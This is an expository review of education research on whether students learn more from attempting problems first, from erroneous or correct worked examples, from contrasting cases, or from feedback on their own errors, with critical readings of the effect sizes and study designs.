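Kapur tested the lesson in 2012 with 133 ninth-graders at a public school in Singapore. The same teacher taught all the classes, for four 50-minute periods.

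| Productive failure classes | Direct instruction classes |
|---|---|
| Students try the striker problem for 40 minutes without help | Teacher explains the concept with worked examples; students solve a similar problem after each one, and the class discusses their errors |
| Teacher compares the students' solutions with each other, then works through the standard one | Students solve the striker problem, and the teacher discusses their solutions |
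| Students solve three practice problems, and the class discusses them | Students solve the same three problems, and the class discusses them |

The groups in the productive failure classes came up with six solutions each on average, but no group found the standard deviation or any other measure that worked consistently. On a test the next day, these students did better on conceptual understanding and on transfer to normalization, a related idea that nobody had taught them. They were no worse at calculating a standard deviation. Students who had generated more solutions also learned more, although stronger students may simply generate more solutions.

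Students in both sets of classes made mistakes and had them discussed, so Kapur did not compare students who failed with students who didn't. The classes differed in whether the attempt or the explanation came first, but also in several other ways. Kapur assigned whole classes rather than individual students. Only the productive failure students saw the teacher compare a range of flawed solutions. This had in effect just taught them how to answer some of the conceptual questions, which asked students to find and repair what was missing from a flawed solution.

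### Which should come first

The largest summary of this research, a 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur, covers 166 comparisons of problem-first and instruction-first lessons, with more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for starting with the problem, on tests of conceptual understanding and transfer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). This means the average student who tried the problem first scored higher than about 64% of those who received instruction first. On procedural tests, the two groups did equally well, so a teacher who only wants students to learn a procedure, such as calculating a standard deviation, has no reason to start with the problem.

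The advantage reached 0.58 in studies that followed Kapur's design principles closely. It was larger when students worked in groups and when the teacher's explanation built on their solutions. This use of students' solutions is the closest thing to critique in this research, because the teacher explains what is right and what is missing in each attempt. Children in second to fifth grade did slightly better with instruction first, perhaps because they knew too little to produce useful attempts. Instruction first also worked slightly better for general skills such as designing a controlled experiment. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to save the method for three to five important concepts per semester.

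Sinha and Kapur also estimated a "true" effect of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies, but 0.36 is the better figure. Such a correction would not normally more than double an effect. The method also uses only statistically significant results, so if the effect varies between studies, the 0.87 mostly reflects the studies that succeeded.

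Cognitive load researchers have a more basic objection, that the groups in these studies often differed in more than the order of teaching. In 85 of the 166 comparisons, researchers assigned whole classes, which might also have had different teachers or prompts. The other 81 used random assignment and changed only the order, but they met only 32% of Kapur's design principles on average, compared with 77% for the classroom studies. Most of the evidence on the full method therefore comes from studies that can't isolate the effect of order. Sinha and Kapur reply that an experimenter who strips down both lessons until they match may end up comparing two bad lessons. That is a fair point, but it leaves open whether students in the fuller version benefit from failing first or from the richer teaching afterwards.

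Sweller and two colleagues ran a direct test in 2020 with 64 ten-year-olds in Australia. The children had to work out which light bulb was the most efficient by dividing the light energy each one gave out by the electrical energy it took in. The researchers randomly assigned some children to try the problems for 15 minutes before a 25-minute lesson, while the rest read about something unrelated and tried the problems afterwards. All the children heard the same lesson at the same time, which covered why it is wrong to choose the brightest bulb, a common mistake.

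The children who had the lesson first did better on similar problems, and the two groups did equally well on transfer problems. In a second experiment with 71 children, the researchers added a step to the calculation, and those taught first did better on both kinds of problem. Cognitive load theory predicts this, since children who tried the problems first had to search for a method while handling at least eight connected pieces of information.

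This is good evidence that an attempt followed by a correction doesn't always beat an explanation followed by practice. It is weaker evidence against Kapur, because the children were in the age group for which his own meta-analysis slightly favors instruction first, and the teacher didn't discuss the children's solutions.

Other studies of whether problems should come before instruction also give little support to the view that failing first is valuable in itself. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, found that delaying instruction did not by itself improve understanding, and that students learned procedures better with instruction first. Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga, in *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, found no difference in conceptual knowledge between giving a problem before an example and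 giving the example first, for either simple or complex material.

Some cognitive load researchers now study when it works to have students attempt a problem first and when it works to explain first. Chen and Kalyuga (2019) suggest that the best order may depend on the complexity of the material, the type of knowledge and how much the learner already knows. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, also argue that teachers should consider complexity when deciding how to use investigations. These views fit most of the results. An initial attempt seems most worthwhile when older students are learning a concept they can already reason about and the teacher then uses what they tried. For a long, unfamiliar procedure, the explanation should probably come first.

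### Mistakes made on purpose

In 2022, the psychologists Wong and Lim reported that students learn more when they deliberately make mistakes and correct them, even with the correct answer in front of them. In their method, a student copies out a definition with a plausible mistake in it, then crosses the mistake out and corrects it. For instance, the student might write that proprioception is information about the position and movement of the eyes, then cross out "eyes" and write "body". Students in Singapore who did this remembered far more definitions than when they copied them correctly and underlined the main idea. The effect size was 1.30, which is very large for a study technique. Later papers from the same group reported benefits for transfer and for mathematics.

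In *Erring on the Side of Caution*, Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the effect in two experiments, having published their plans in advance. In a laboratory experiment closely modelled on the original, 45 students in England studied 36 definitions from biology and neuroscience. They recalled 38.3% of the definitions they had deliberately got wrong and then corrected, and 38.1% of those they had copied. The researchers suspected that the students had known too little biology to invent plausible mistakes, so they ran an online experiment in which 46 adults studied trivia facts instead. One fact was that the sunfish produces more eggs than any other known vertebrate, which participants could plausibly get wrong by naming a different vertebrate. They recalled 71.0% of the facts they had deliberately got wrong and corrected, and 72.1% of those they had copied.

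A failure to find an effect can mean that an experiment was too small. Mera and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favored "no difference" by about 6 to 1 in the first experiment and 5 to 1 in the second. Students in Singapore may be more used to learning from errors, which could explain why the results differ. But Wong and Lim excluded 10% of their participants without giving much detail, and did not share their data when asked. Until another group finds the effect, students have no good reason to adopt the technique. The replications did not test mathematics, so the claim about mathematics still depends on the original group's work.

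The deliberate errors did little harm, however. Participants rarely repeated them on the final tests, where they made up 1% of mistakes in the first experiment and 12% in the second.

These results do not contradict the experiments with *frog* and *pond*. A person who guesses *toad* wants to know whether the guess is right, while a person who writes "eyes" on purpose already knows that it is wrong. Mera and colleagues suggest that errors may help only when the learner still has something to find out.

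### One's own mistakes and other people's

In memory experiments, people don't seem to learn as much from someone else's mistake as from their own. This is inconvenient for teachers, who could otherwise prepare one good mistake for the whole class. Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) found that guessing stopped helping when the experimenters determined which wrong word people produced, instead of letting them come up with their own. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from searching memory, since a person who is given *toad* doesn't need to look through what they know about frogs.

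In a 2014 study of 136 eighth-grade mathematics students in Singapore, Kapur had one group try to invent a measure of spread and another study and evaluate solutions that similar students had invented. Both groups then received the same instruction. The students who had worked on their own solutions did better on conceptual understanding and transfer, and about equally well on procedures. In another 2014 experiment by Kapur, students who examined their classmates' failed attempts before the lesson did better than students who had the lesson first.

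With words, *toad* is wrong only because the experimenter had another word in mind, whereas in mathematics a bad measure of consistency fails for a reason that a student can work out, whoever invented the measure. The student who invented it has probably also thought about what it was supposed to achieve, which may be why Kapur's students learned more from their own failures.

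## The case for comparing solutions and cases side by side

Tom could read Mandy's solution line by line, agree with all of it, and still forget to multiply the 1 next time, because nothing in her solution draws his attention to that step. He could also make the mistake, hear that his answer is wrong, and look for the error in the wrong line. Researchers who favor comparison think beginners often can't tell which feature matters in a right or wrong solution. They suggest putting the solution next to another in which that feature is different. The other solution can contain a mistake or use a different correct method, so a teacher can accept this argument without taking a side in the dispute over examples and errors.

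People of all ages seem to learn by comparison. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) cites studies of babies learning to tell dogs from cats, preschoolers learning new words and business students learning to negotiate contracts.

### What beginners overlook

Schwartz and Bransford (1998) point out in *A Time for Telling* that everyone understands a sentence about a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors, but an expert pictures something much more specific than most readers do. Dressmaker's shears are heavy, one finger hole is large enough for two or three fingers, and the blades are off-center so one can rest on the table. Someone who sees only this pair has little reason to look at the holes. The difference is hard to miss when the shears are next to a barber's pair, which has a hook on one hole for resting a finger.

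Schwartz and Bransford also describe an older experiment in which adults learned names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, one group copied the letters for 12 minutes, another spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other one, and a third did not see the letters. The group that contrasted the letters learned the names significantly faster, while the group that copied them took as long as the group that had never seen them.

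One common explanation comes from structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner developed to explain analogies. When people compare two things, they match up the corresponding parts, which makes them notice what the two have in common and where the matching parts differ. A person copying one letter at a time doesn't have a second letter to match it with.

### A good pair and a bad pair

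Many algebra students mix up the rules for adding and multiplying powers. One pair of expressions in this table comes from *Learning to Solve Trigonometry Problems That Involve Algebraic Transformation Skills* and shows the difference between the two rules. The other pair is invented, and all the equations are correct.

| | One case | The other case | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair | y³ + y³ = 2y³ | y³ × y³ = y⁶ | the operation |
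| Bad pair | y³ + y³ = 2y³ | 4a² × a⁵ = 4a⁷ | the operation, the letter, the exponents and the number in front |

In the good pair, the left-hand sides differ only in the operation, so the operation must be why the exponent changes in one case and not the other. In the bad pair, a student could just as well conclude that you add the exponents when they are unequal, or when there is a number in front. Someone who already knows the rule sees immediately that the operation is what matters, so a teacher can easily pick a bad pair without realizing it.

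Even with the good pair, a student who sees y³ × y³ = y⁶ might think that multiplying two powers doubles the exponent. The teacher could rule this out by adding y³ × y⁴ = y⁷, since 7 is not double 3 or 4. Starting with y² × y² = y⁴ would have been worse, because 4 is also 2 × 2, so a student could think that you multiply the exponents. Teachers therefore usually need several contrasts, chosen with the likely wrong rules in mind.

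Some experimental evidence supports changing only one thing between cases. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, cite a 1992 study by Mary Gick and Katherine Paterson, who found that people learned and transferred more when the material included cases that differed on a single dimension. Choosing cases carefully may not be enough when they are complicated. Roelle and Berthold, in *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, argue that learners may then need more guidance than a prompt to compare.

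### A wrong solution beside a right one

Kelley Durkin, one of the researchers behind the worksheet with Mandy and Erica, tested whether a mistake makes a comparison more useful. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (Durkin, 2009), she randomly assigned 74 fourth and fifth graders to compare either two correct examples or a correct example and an incorrect one. The examples were about the size of decimals. Many children think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. The children who saw a mistake next to a correct solution learned the correct procedures and remembered the key concepts better. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's 2012 article on the same question also reported gains in both conceptual and procedural knowledge.

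Both groups in this experiment compared examples, so comparison alone can't explain the difference. But the mistake may have helped only because the children could compare it with something correct. In her later dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, Durkin (2012) writes that incorrect examples might work because students compare them with correct ones, or simply because they expose students to common misconceptions.

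*The influence of the order and congruency* (2022) reviews studies that offer a rough way to choose between these explanations. Of the eight that compared incorrect examples with correct ones, four found the incorrect examples better, three found no advantage, and one found them worse. Of the seven that compared a mixture of correct and incorrect examples with correct ones alone, six favored the mixture. The results were especially consistent when researchers told students to compare the two solutions. This count ignores how large and careful the studies were, but it suggests that a mistake is more useful when the learner has a correct solution to compare it with.

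A learner who sees two solutions side by side may still miss the difference that matters. Mandy and Tom start from the same equation and make only one decision differently, but all five lines of their solutions differ as a result. For instance, Mandy has 2y + 5 = 11 where Tom has 2y + 1 = 9, although both correctly subtracted 3y. A student who doesn't know how brackets work may well see only that the solutions disagree on every line. The pair makes a much better contrast if the teacher marks the first line or shows only that line. Some researchers who use erroneous examples highlight the errors for this reason.

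Barbieri and Silla examined the written work from the factoring experiment with the fictitious Himanshu to see what students do with a mistake after seeing it. All three groups who studied examples made fewer of the targeted errors during practice than the control group, and this statistically accounted for their better scores on algebra concepts. The students who saw Himanshu's mistake also wrote more explanations of the principles behind the procedure, which helped account for their results on solving equations.

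This fits the psychologist Robert Siegler's theory that people know several strategies for a type of problem, and that these strategies compete each time they face it. On this view, learning why a wrong strategy fails makes a student less likely to use it, whereas a correct example only strengthens the right one. However, Barbieri and Silla couldn't randomly assign students to write good explanations, so the students who wrote them might have solved more equations anyway.

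### Who can use a wrong solution

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) taught people to solve probability problems using either only correct examples or a mixture in which half contained errors. *The influence of the order and congruency* reports that people with less prior knowledge, as measured by a pretest, learned more from the correct examples, while those who scored higher learned more from the mixture. Tithi and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic proofs, and cognitive load theory predicts both results.

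Later studies have not settled whether the benefit of erroneous examples depends on prior knowledge. In a 2014 study of sixth graders learning fractions, Heemsoth and Heinze found that the quarter of students with the least prior knowledge learned more from correct examples, while the quarter with the most learned more from erroneous ones. But the interaction between prior knowledge and example type was not statistically significant in an analysis of all the students. Beege and colleagues (2021) found that erroneous examples helped people with high prior knowledge and made no difference to the rest. Three other studies, including Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's, found no sign that prior knowledge mattered. Two of those three split their students into two groups at the median, which discards information and so makes a real interaction harder to detect.

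Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that erroneous examples were especially helpful to algebra students who knew little, which seems to conflict with Große and Renkl. However, the study compared students given erroneous examples with a combined group, some of whom had studied correct examples and some of whom had only solved problems. The result could therefore mean that erroneous examples are better than unaided practice for weak students, which would not contradict Große and Renkl.

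It seems sensible to start beginners on correct solutions and add mistakes once they have a chance of recognizing them. The evidence for an exact order is weaker. *The influence of the order and congruency* also reports an experiment in which 83 university students learned calculation methods from Vedic mathematics. Some saw a correct example before an erroneous one and others saw them in the reverse order, and the two groups performed equally well afterwards. Students who saw the correct example first reported a lower mental load, while those who saw the erroneous one first judged their own performance more accurately.

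### An average of 0.136

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with either correct examples or problem solving. The average effect was statistically significant but small (g = 0.136). It puts the average student who studied erroneous examples ahead of about 55% of students in the comparison groups.

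The average of 0.136 is hard to interpret because it combines comparisons with two kinds of control group. Suppose that erroneous examples are as good as correct ones, and that both improve on problem solving by 0.48, the average for worked examples in mathematics. Comparisons with correct examples would then give an effect of 0, and comparisons with problem solving would give 0.48. If 28% of the comparisons were with problem solving, the overall average would be 0.28 × 0.48 ≈ 0.13. So an average of 0.136 is not good evidence that students learn more from erroneous examples than from correct ones.

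A small average can also hide cases where erroneous examples are very useful. If a quarter of the studies had an effect of 0.6 and the rest had an effect of −0.02, the average would be 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.135. A teacher who could recognize situations like those in the successful quarter would gain much more from erroneous examples than one who used them indiscriminately. The interaction Große and Renkl found could also produce a small average, as expertise reversal can for correct examples.

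Alemdag and colleagues found that studies of erroneous examples were more successful when students were prompted to explain the error or received an explanation of it than when they got neither. An explanation of someone else's error is essentially a critique of that person's work, so this is some of the best evidence so far that explaining a mistake adds something beyond showing it. As with any critique, though, the explanation may help mainly by revealing the correct line.

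This finding seems to conflict with *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, which found smaller effects for examples with self-explanation prompts than for examples without them. Both results come from comparing different studies, so neither is certain. But both could be right, because a student who skips the explanation can still learn from a correct solution, whereas an erroneous one like Tom's leaves the student with only incorrect algebra.

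The individual experiments show how much depends on what students do with the errors. *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups in a study of 208 middle school students. One group found, explained and corrected a fictitious student's errors with decimals, while the other solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The group that worked on errors did better on a delayed test and was better at judging whether an answer was correct. This work may be unpleasant, since *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019) associates erroneous examples with confusion and frustration as well as with better results.

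By contrast, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no benefit from adding erroneous examples to an online fraction tutor for undergraduates (*Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*). Those students were already practicing with a tutor, so the examples may have had less to add.

*Analysing The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Third-Grade Students' Problem-Solving Proficiency* (García Olivares, del Olmo-Muñoz et al., 2024) reports a benefit from having students look for mistakes, but the result is easy to misread. Over six weeks, 85 Spanish third graders learned to solve word problems. Two classes studied correct examples, and two studied examples that might contain mistakes and had to find and fix any. The classes that looked for mistakes scored significantly higher at the end, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores.

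All the children got the solutions after each session, but only those in the erroneous-example classes got sheets with the errors highlighted and a prompt to explain what they had learned. Those children also worked on each example, while the others only read theirs. The erroneous examples, the highlighting, the explaining and the extra activity may each have helped. With only two classes in each condition, the result could also reflect differences between the classes.

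A systematic review by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) covers 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a University of Maine at Presque Isle summary for teachers, the review concludes that erroneous examples can teach students both what to do and what not to do, but that the benefit depends heavily on the prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task and the learner's prior knowledge. The summary advises teachers to ask questions such as "Why is this step wrong?" and to introduce more error analysis as students gain expertise. This advice is reasonable and agrees with most of the experiments above.

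### Two correct solutions

Mandy's and Erica's solutions are both correct, so a student who compares them learns about choosing a method, not about a mistake. The cleanest evidence that the comparison itself matters comes from studies Rittle-Johnson and Star published in 2007 and 2009. Some students compared alternative solutions side by side, while others saw the solutions one after another. Schwartz and colleagues report that the students who compared them became more flexible in their choice of algebraic method.

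Barbieri and Silla note, however, that other work by Rittle-Johnson and her colleagues found side-by-side comparison difficult for students with little prior knowledge. A student who has never seen either method has to learn both at once, then hold both in mind to see how they differ.

Schwartz and Bransford had students compare data instead of solutions. The students were learning about human memory, and their cases were simplified results from classic experiments. In one set, six people list what happens when they visit the doctor. Five mention checking in with the receptionist and five mention reading a magazine, but only one mentions undressing. A student who compares the lists can notice that people largely agree on the standard events. A lecture then explains why this matters. For instance, people tend to remember such events best.

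In their first experiment, 21 undergraduates each analyzed cases on one topic and read a summary of cases on another, in which the researchers had already pointed out the patterns. Everyone then heard a lecture on both topics. A week later, the students got about 93% of the true-or-false questions right, whichever way they had prepared. But when they had to predict the results of a new experiment on how well people remember a passage about washing clothes, they mostly used ideas from the cases they had analyzed themselves.

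In another experiment, Schwartz and Bransford divided 36 students into three groups and gave them all the same amount of time.

| First 80 minutes | Next 30 minutes | Possible predictions that students made |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze the cases | Hear a lecture | 43.8% |
| Analyze the cases | Analyze them again | 16.7% |
| Summarize a textbook chapter | Hear a lecture | 14.6% |

Even the most successful group used fewer than two of the four relevant ideas on average, but it did better than the other two groups combined. The students who only analyzed the cases had found many of the patterns but rarely applied them to the new experiment. Schwartz and Bransford think that the contrasts let students notice distinctions, and that students then need somebody to tell them what the distinctions mean.

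Sweller rightly objected that studies of this kind change several things at once. The students who summarized the chapter neither saw the contrasts nor worked with the data, and the table doesn't show which of these caused the difference in results.

### Clowns on buses

Schwartz and colleagues responded by giving all students the same contrasting cases. They taught density to 128 eighth graders with a worksheet about three companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company has two buses of different sizes and packs both equally tightly, but some companies pack their buses more tightly than others. Two of the buses differ in size but carry the same number of clowns, so a student who only counts clowns will give them the same score even though one is obviously more crowded.

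The researchers randomly assigned students within each class. Half of them first read an explanation of density with the formula and a worked example, and then calculated the density for each company. The other half had to invent a single "crowdedness index" that worked for all three companies. After three more lessons of this sort on density and speed, they finally heard a lecture with the standard explanation. (The students who got the formulas first had already heard this lecture on the second day.)

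| Average score | Invented an index first | Got the formula first |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the worksheet a day later, with the right ratios | 75.5% | 52.3% |
| Word problems on density and speed | 70.1% | 75.2% |
| Using ratios to describe how stiff a trampoline is, three weeks later | 53.5% | 23.0% |

The difference on word problems could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear, with effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.66. Stiffness is unrelated to clowns or density except that it is also a ratio, here between the number of people on the trampoline and how far it stretches. Both groups could use the formula they had learned, but the students who had invented an index were more likely to see that a new problem called for the same kind of thinking.

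A second experiment with 120 students helps explain why. The researchers filmed some of the pairs and counted how often they switched their attention from one company to another. Pairs inventing an index switched about 20 times, compared with 6 times for pairs who had the formula. The pairs with the formula mostly divided clowns by compartments for one company, wrote down the answer and moved on to the next. They had no reason to compare the companies, so they hardly used the well-chosen contrasts between them.

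This is not clear support for productive failure, because the students rarely failed. In the second experiment, students who invented an index got 85% of the worksheet answers right, compared with 92% for those who had the formula. The contrasts seem to have been good enough for the inventing students to find the answer. Low achievers also benefited from inventing an index. They used ratios on 41% of the trampoline problems, compared with 33% for high achievers who got the formula first.

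The contrasts also gave students some of the feedback a teacher would. When a student's index gives the same score to a packed bus and a roomy one, the student can see that something is wrong with the index. Loibl and colleagues suggest that cases that differ in one feature at a time can provide this kind of feedback. Like a critique, it shows the learner where an idea fails, but it doesn't give away the solution.

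Since both groups had the same worksheet, the experiments don't show how much the contrasts contributed. Schwartz and colleagues suggest comparing their worksheet with one on which all the companies pack their clowns equally tightly, and they predict that students would learn less from the uniform one. They also concede that the students who got the formula first might have remembered the ratios better if the teacher had shown them the pattern on the worksheet before they started.

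### How well comparison works on average

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013), the main meta-analysis of this research, found an average effect of 0.50 for comparing cases (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). This puts the average learner who compared cases ahead of about 69% of those who did not. The effect is much larger than the average of 0.136 for erroneous examples, but the two averages come from studies with different control groups, so they don't show that two correct cases are better than a correct one and a wrong one.

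Alfieri and colleagues tested 15 factors that might explain why some studies found larger effects than others, and four reliably did. Effects were larger when learners were given the general principle after comparing the cases, which agrees with Schwartz and Bransford's experiments. They were also larger for perceptual material, so the effect in mathematics teaching is probably below 0.50. Effects were larger on immediate tests too, so some of the benefit may fade.

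Learners also gained more when researchers asked them to look for similarities, which is more surprising because the argument for contrasting cases is usually about differences. The clown worksheet may show how the two fit together. Students had to find one index that worked for every company, so they were looking for what the companies had in common, but they could find it only by accounting for how the buses differed.

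It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from comparing. Students who compare cases usually have to explain them as well, and explaining can help people learn even from a single example. Sidney and colleagues (2015) point out that the gains from contrasting cases could come from comparison, explanation or both, and that researchers knew little about which. So someone who wants to drop one of them, for example to save time, can't tell from most of these studies which to keep.

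## Classroom experiments that pit examples against feedback on errors

A few research teams have run experiments in chemistry, geometry, statistics, algebra and foreign-language writing that include both Sweller's worked examples and the feedback on errors that Metcalfe favors. Many of the experiments described earlier don't test the two directly against each other.

### Four versions of a chemistry lesson

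McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2016), in *The efficiency of worked examples compared to erroneous examples, tutored problem solving*, report two classroom experiments on stoichiometry, the part of chemistry in which students multiply ratios to work out, for example, how much water a given amount of hydrogen will produce. They had already described the first experiment in detail in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* (2014). They randomly assigned students at two American high schools to four versions of the same web-based lesson, and 155 students completed it. Everyone worked through ten problems, but in different ways:

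- Some watched short videos of correct solutions and chose the reason for each step from a menu.
- Some watched similar videos with one to four mistakes in them, which they had to find and fix.
- Some solved the problems with a computer tutor, which responded to errors at each step and offered up to five hints, the last of which gave the answer to that step.
- Some solved the problems without help and found out at the end whether they were right.

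The tutored problems are the closest of the four to critique, because the tutor reacts to each student's own mistakes.

| Average per student | Worked examples | Erroneous examples | Tutored problems | Untutored problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before (out of 101) | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| Score after | 68.5 | 68.3 | 71.1 | 66.4 |
| Minutes on the ten problems | 19.8 | 37.2 | 62.4 | 52.1 |
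| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The final scores did not differ reliably, but students with worked examples finished in just over half the time of the next fastest group and less than a third of the time tutored students took. They also found the work easier. The researchers did not find the expertise reversal they had expected, in which worked examples and tutoring would suit students who knew little chemistry and the other two versions would suit those who knew more.

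McLaren and colleagues suspected that the scores were equal because they had accidentally given everyone worked examples. When students in the erroneous-example and untutored groups got a problem wrong, which happened 81% of the time, the program showed them the full correct solution. They studied it for an average of 31 and 43 seconds, respectively, about as long as one of the videos. Tutored students could click through the hints until they had every step.

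The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with less feedback, first reported in *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software* (2015). Students found out only whether their work was correct and did not see a full solution afterwards. The scores were again equal. Worked examples took 48% to 69% less time than the other versions, compared with 46% to 68% less in the first experiment.

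So the solutions shown as feedback can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps students learned much of the chemistry from the parts of the lesson they all shared. In the first experiment, all the students watched the same instructional videos and, after every two problems, solved one without help.

The finding that the groups did equally well is also imprecise. With about 40 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between correct and erroneous examples extends roughly 8 points either way, or 0.4 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.136, the average for erroneous examples. The students also took the test at the end of the lessons, whereas in the decimals study by Adams, McLaren and colleagues, the benefit of erroneous examples appeared on a delayed test.

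The time saving is much clearer than the equality of the scores, and a teacher would naturally want to use the saved time. At the pace of the first experiment, a student could study about 30 examples in the time a tutored student took for ten problems. The extra examples might raise scores, or the student might get bored and stop paying attention. These experiments didn't test which would happen, because students with worked examples saw no more problems than anyone else.

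### Adding examples to a computer tutor

In *The worked-example effect* (2009), Rolf Schwonke and his colleagues tested whether adding examples would improve a geometry tutor that already gave feedback and hints. Some students used the standard version and had to supply every answer. Others used a version with faded examples, which left more of the answers to them as they went on. Both groups had to give a reason for every step.

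*Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* describes what appear to be the same two experiments, with 50 and 30 students in a laboratory in Freiburg. Students who had examples took less time in both. In the smaller experiment they also understood the concepts better, but this evidence is weak. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and the result would have missed the usual significance threshold on a two-tailed test.

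The same project also ran four studies in rural Pennsylvania schools, with 45 to 104 students each, but found no difference in how long students took. Three of the four found no difference in test scores either. The Freiburg students were inexperienced with the tutor, so they may have been unusually slow at solving problems in it. In one of the Pennsylvania studies, the examples appeared only as hints, which gave students less chance to save time.

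The most successful version used each student's performance to decide when to stop giving answers. In one of the Pennsylvania studies, students who used it did better on a delayed test than those who solved every problem themselves. In a later Freiburg study of 57 students, the group that used it did better on transfer than the other two groups combined, one of which had examples that faded on a fixed schedule. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a tutor can use a student's errors to choose the next example as well as to comment on the last attempt.

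In *Comparing Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, Weitz, Salden and colleagues (2010) tested plainer examples, without fading or prompts to explain, in a college statistics course. For calculation problems, some students worked through one problem with a tutor and then tried a similar one. Others read a worked example before trying the similar problem. Both groups could get help from the tutor if they got the similar problem wrong.

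The students who read examples took 18 minutes on average, compared with 26 for those who had tutoring throughout. They scored lower on the final test, 55% against 63%. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.23), but an earlier study by the same team also found tutoring better for calculations and worked examples better for conceptual questions.

Students with examples learned faster but possibly learned less, so whether the examples were more efficient depends on whether a teacher cares more about speed or total learning. The average score before the lesson was about 15%, so students with examples gained 40 percentage points in 18 minutes, or 2.2 per minute. The others gained 48 points in 26 minutes, or 1.9 per minute. If most of the learning happens early in a lesson, a shorter lesson will usually have a better rate, whatever the method.

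Weitz and colleagues point out that the 21% time saving McLaren found in earlier chemistry studies would free four weeks of a 20-week course. This is a good reason to use examples if students learn as much from them, but a weaker one for a teacher who would rather have the extra eight points.

### Preparing for the algebra exam

Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test*, studied eighth graders at a New York City public school who were preparing for the state's Regents algebra exam, which students have to pass to graduate from high school. Over two years, 177 students volunteered for 16 after-school sessions, and 175 completed most of them.

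Every student learned with both methods, one for questions the exam classes as algebra and the other for questions on functions. Four teachers used both methods, and in the second year they swapped the methods between the two topics. The swap was sensible because students improved more on algebra than on functions overall.

For explicit instruction, teachers covered a list of topics in eight 45-minute sessions, in their usual way. For the error-focused method, students took four short tests of past exam questions, with no teaching. After each test, the researchers gave the teacher a summary of the students' errors, and the teacher spent a 45-minute session on those errors the next day.

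Students gained 12.7 percentage points with explicit instruction and 10.6 with the error-focused method, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.7 points in favor of explicit instruction to 0.4 points in favor of the error-focused method.

Metcalfe and colleagues instead emphasize the gain per hour of teaching. Teachers taught for six hours with explicit instruction but only three with the error-focused method, because they didn't teach during the tests. Students gained 2.09 points per hour of teaching with explicit instruction and 3.48 with the error-focused method, a statistically clear difference. These figures don't count the time students spent taking the tests.

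| | Explicit instruction | Error-focused method |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Hours of teaching | 6 | 3 |
| Points per hour of teaching | 2.09 | 3.48 |
| Hours of student time, if each test took 45 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| Points per hour of student time | 2.1 | 1.8 |

On this calculation, the error-focused method loses its advantage once student time is included. That result depends on how long the tests took. If each took half an hour, students spent five hours and gained 10.6 / 5 ≈ 2.1 points per hour, the same as with explicit instruction. The tests probably took longer, because the researchers dropped a fifteenth question after it made one session run short of time.

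The teacher's three hours in this study did not include marking. A machine scored the multiple-choice answers, a research assistant marked the written ones, and a computer tabulated the errors. Half an hour of marking per test would add two hours and cancel the advantage in teaching time, which a teacher might reasonably care about more than student time. Half an hour allows only about 20 seconds per written answer, since each teacher had about 22 students a year and each test had four written questions. The method looks much more attractive for schools whose software can do the marking.

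The hourly figures also include whatever the students learned outside the sessions between the two exams. The students had regular mathematics classes that year, and there was no comparison group without the after-school sessions. If students would have gained 8.5 points without the sessions, explicit instruction would have added 4.2 points in six hours and the error-focused method 2.1 points in three, which is 0.7 points per hour for both. If they would have gained more than 8.5 points, explicit instruction would have been better even per hour of teaching.

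The study shows that teachers can replace half of their exam preparation sessions with tests, without a clear loss in scores, if they then teach from the errors. It doesn't show that the discussion of errors was responsible, because students may also have learned from practicing on real past exam questions during the tests.

### What teachers did with the errors

The four teachers got similar results with explicit instruction but very different results with the error-focused method. Two of them got much larger gains per hour from teaching to errors, while another did about equally well with both methods. (The fourth did somewhat better with errors, but not reliably.)

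All four teachers spent most of their time on questions that many students had got wrong, so addressing errors does not explain why their results differed. The teacher with the weakest results followed the list of common errors most closely. How well the lessons matched a student's own mistakes also did not predict how much that student learned.

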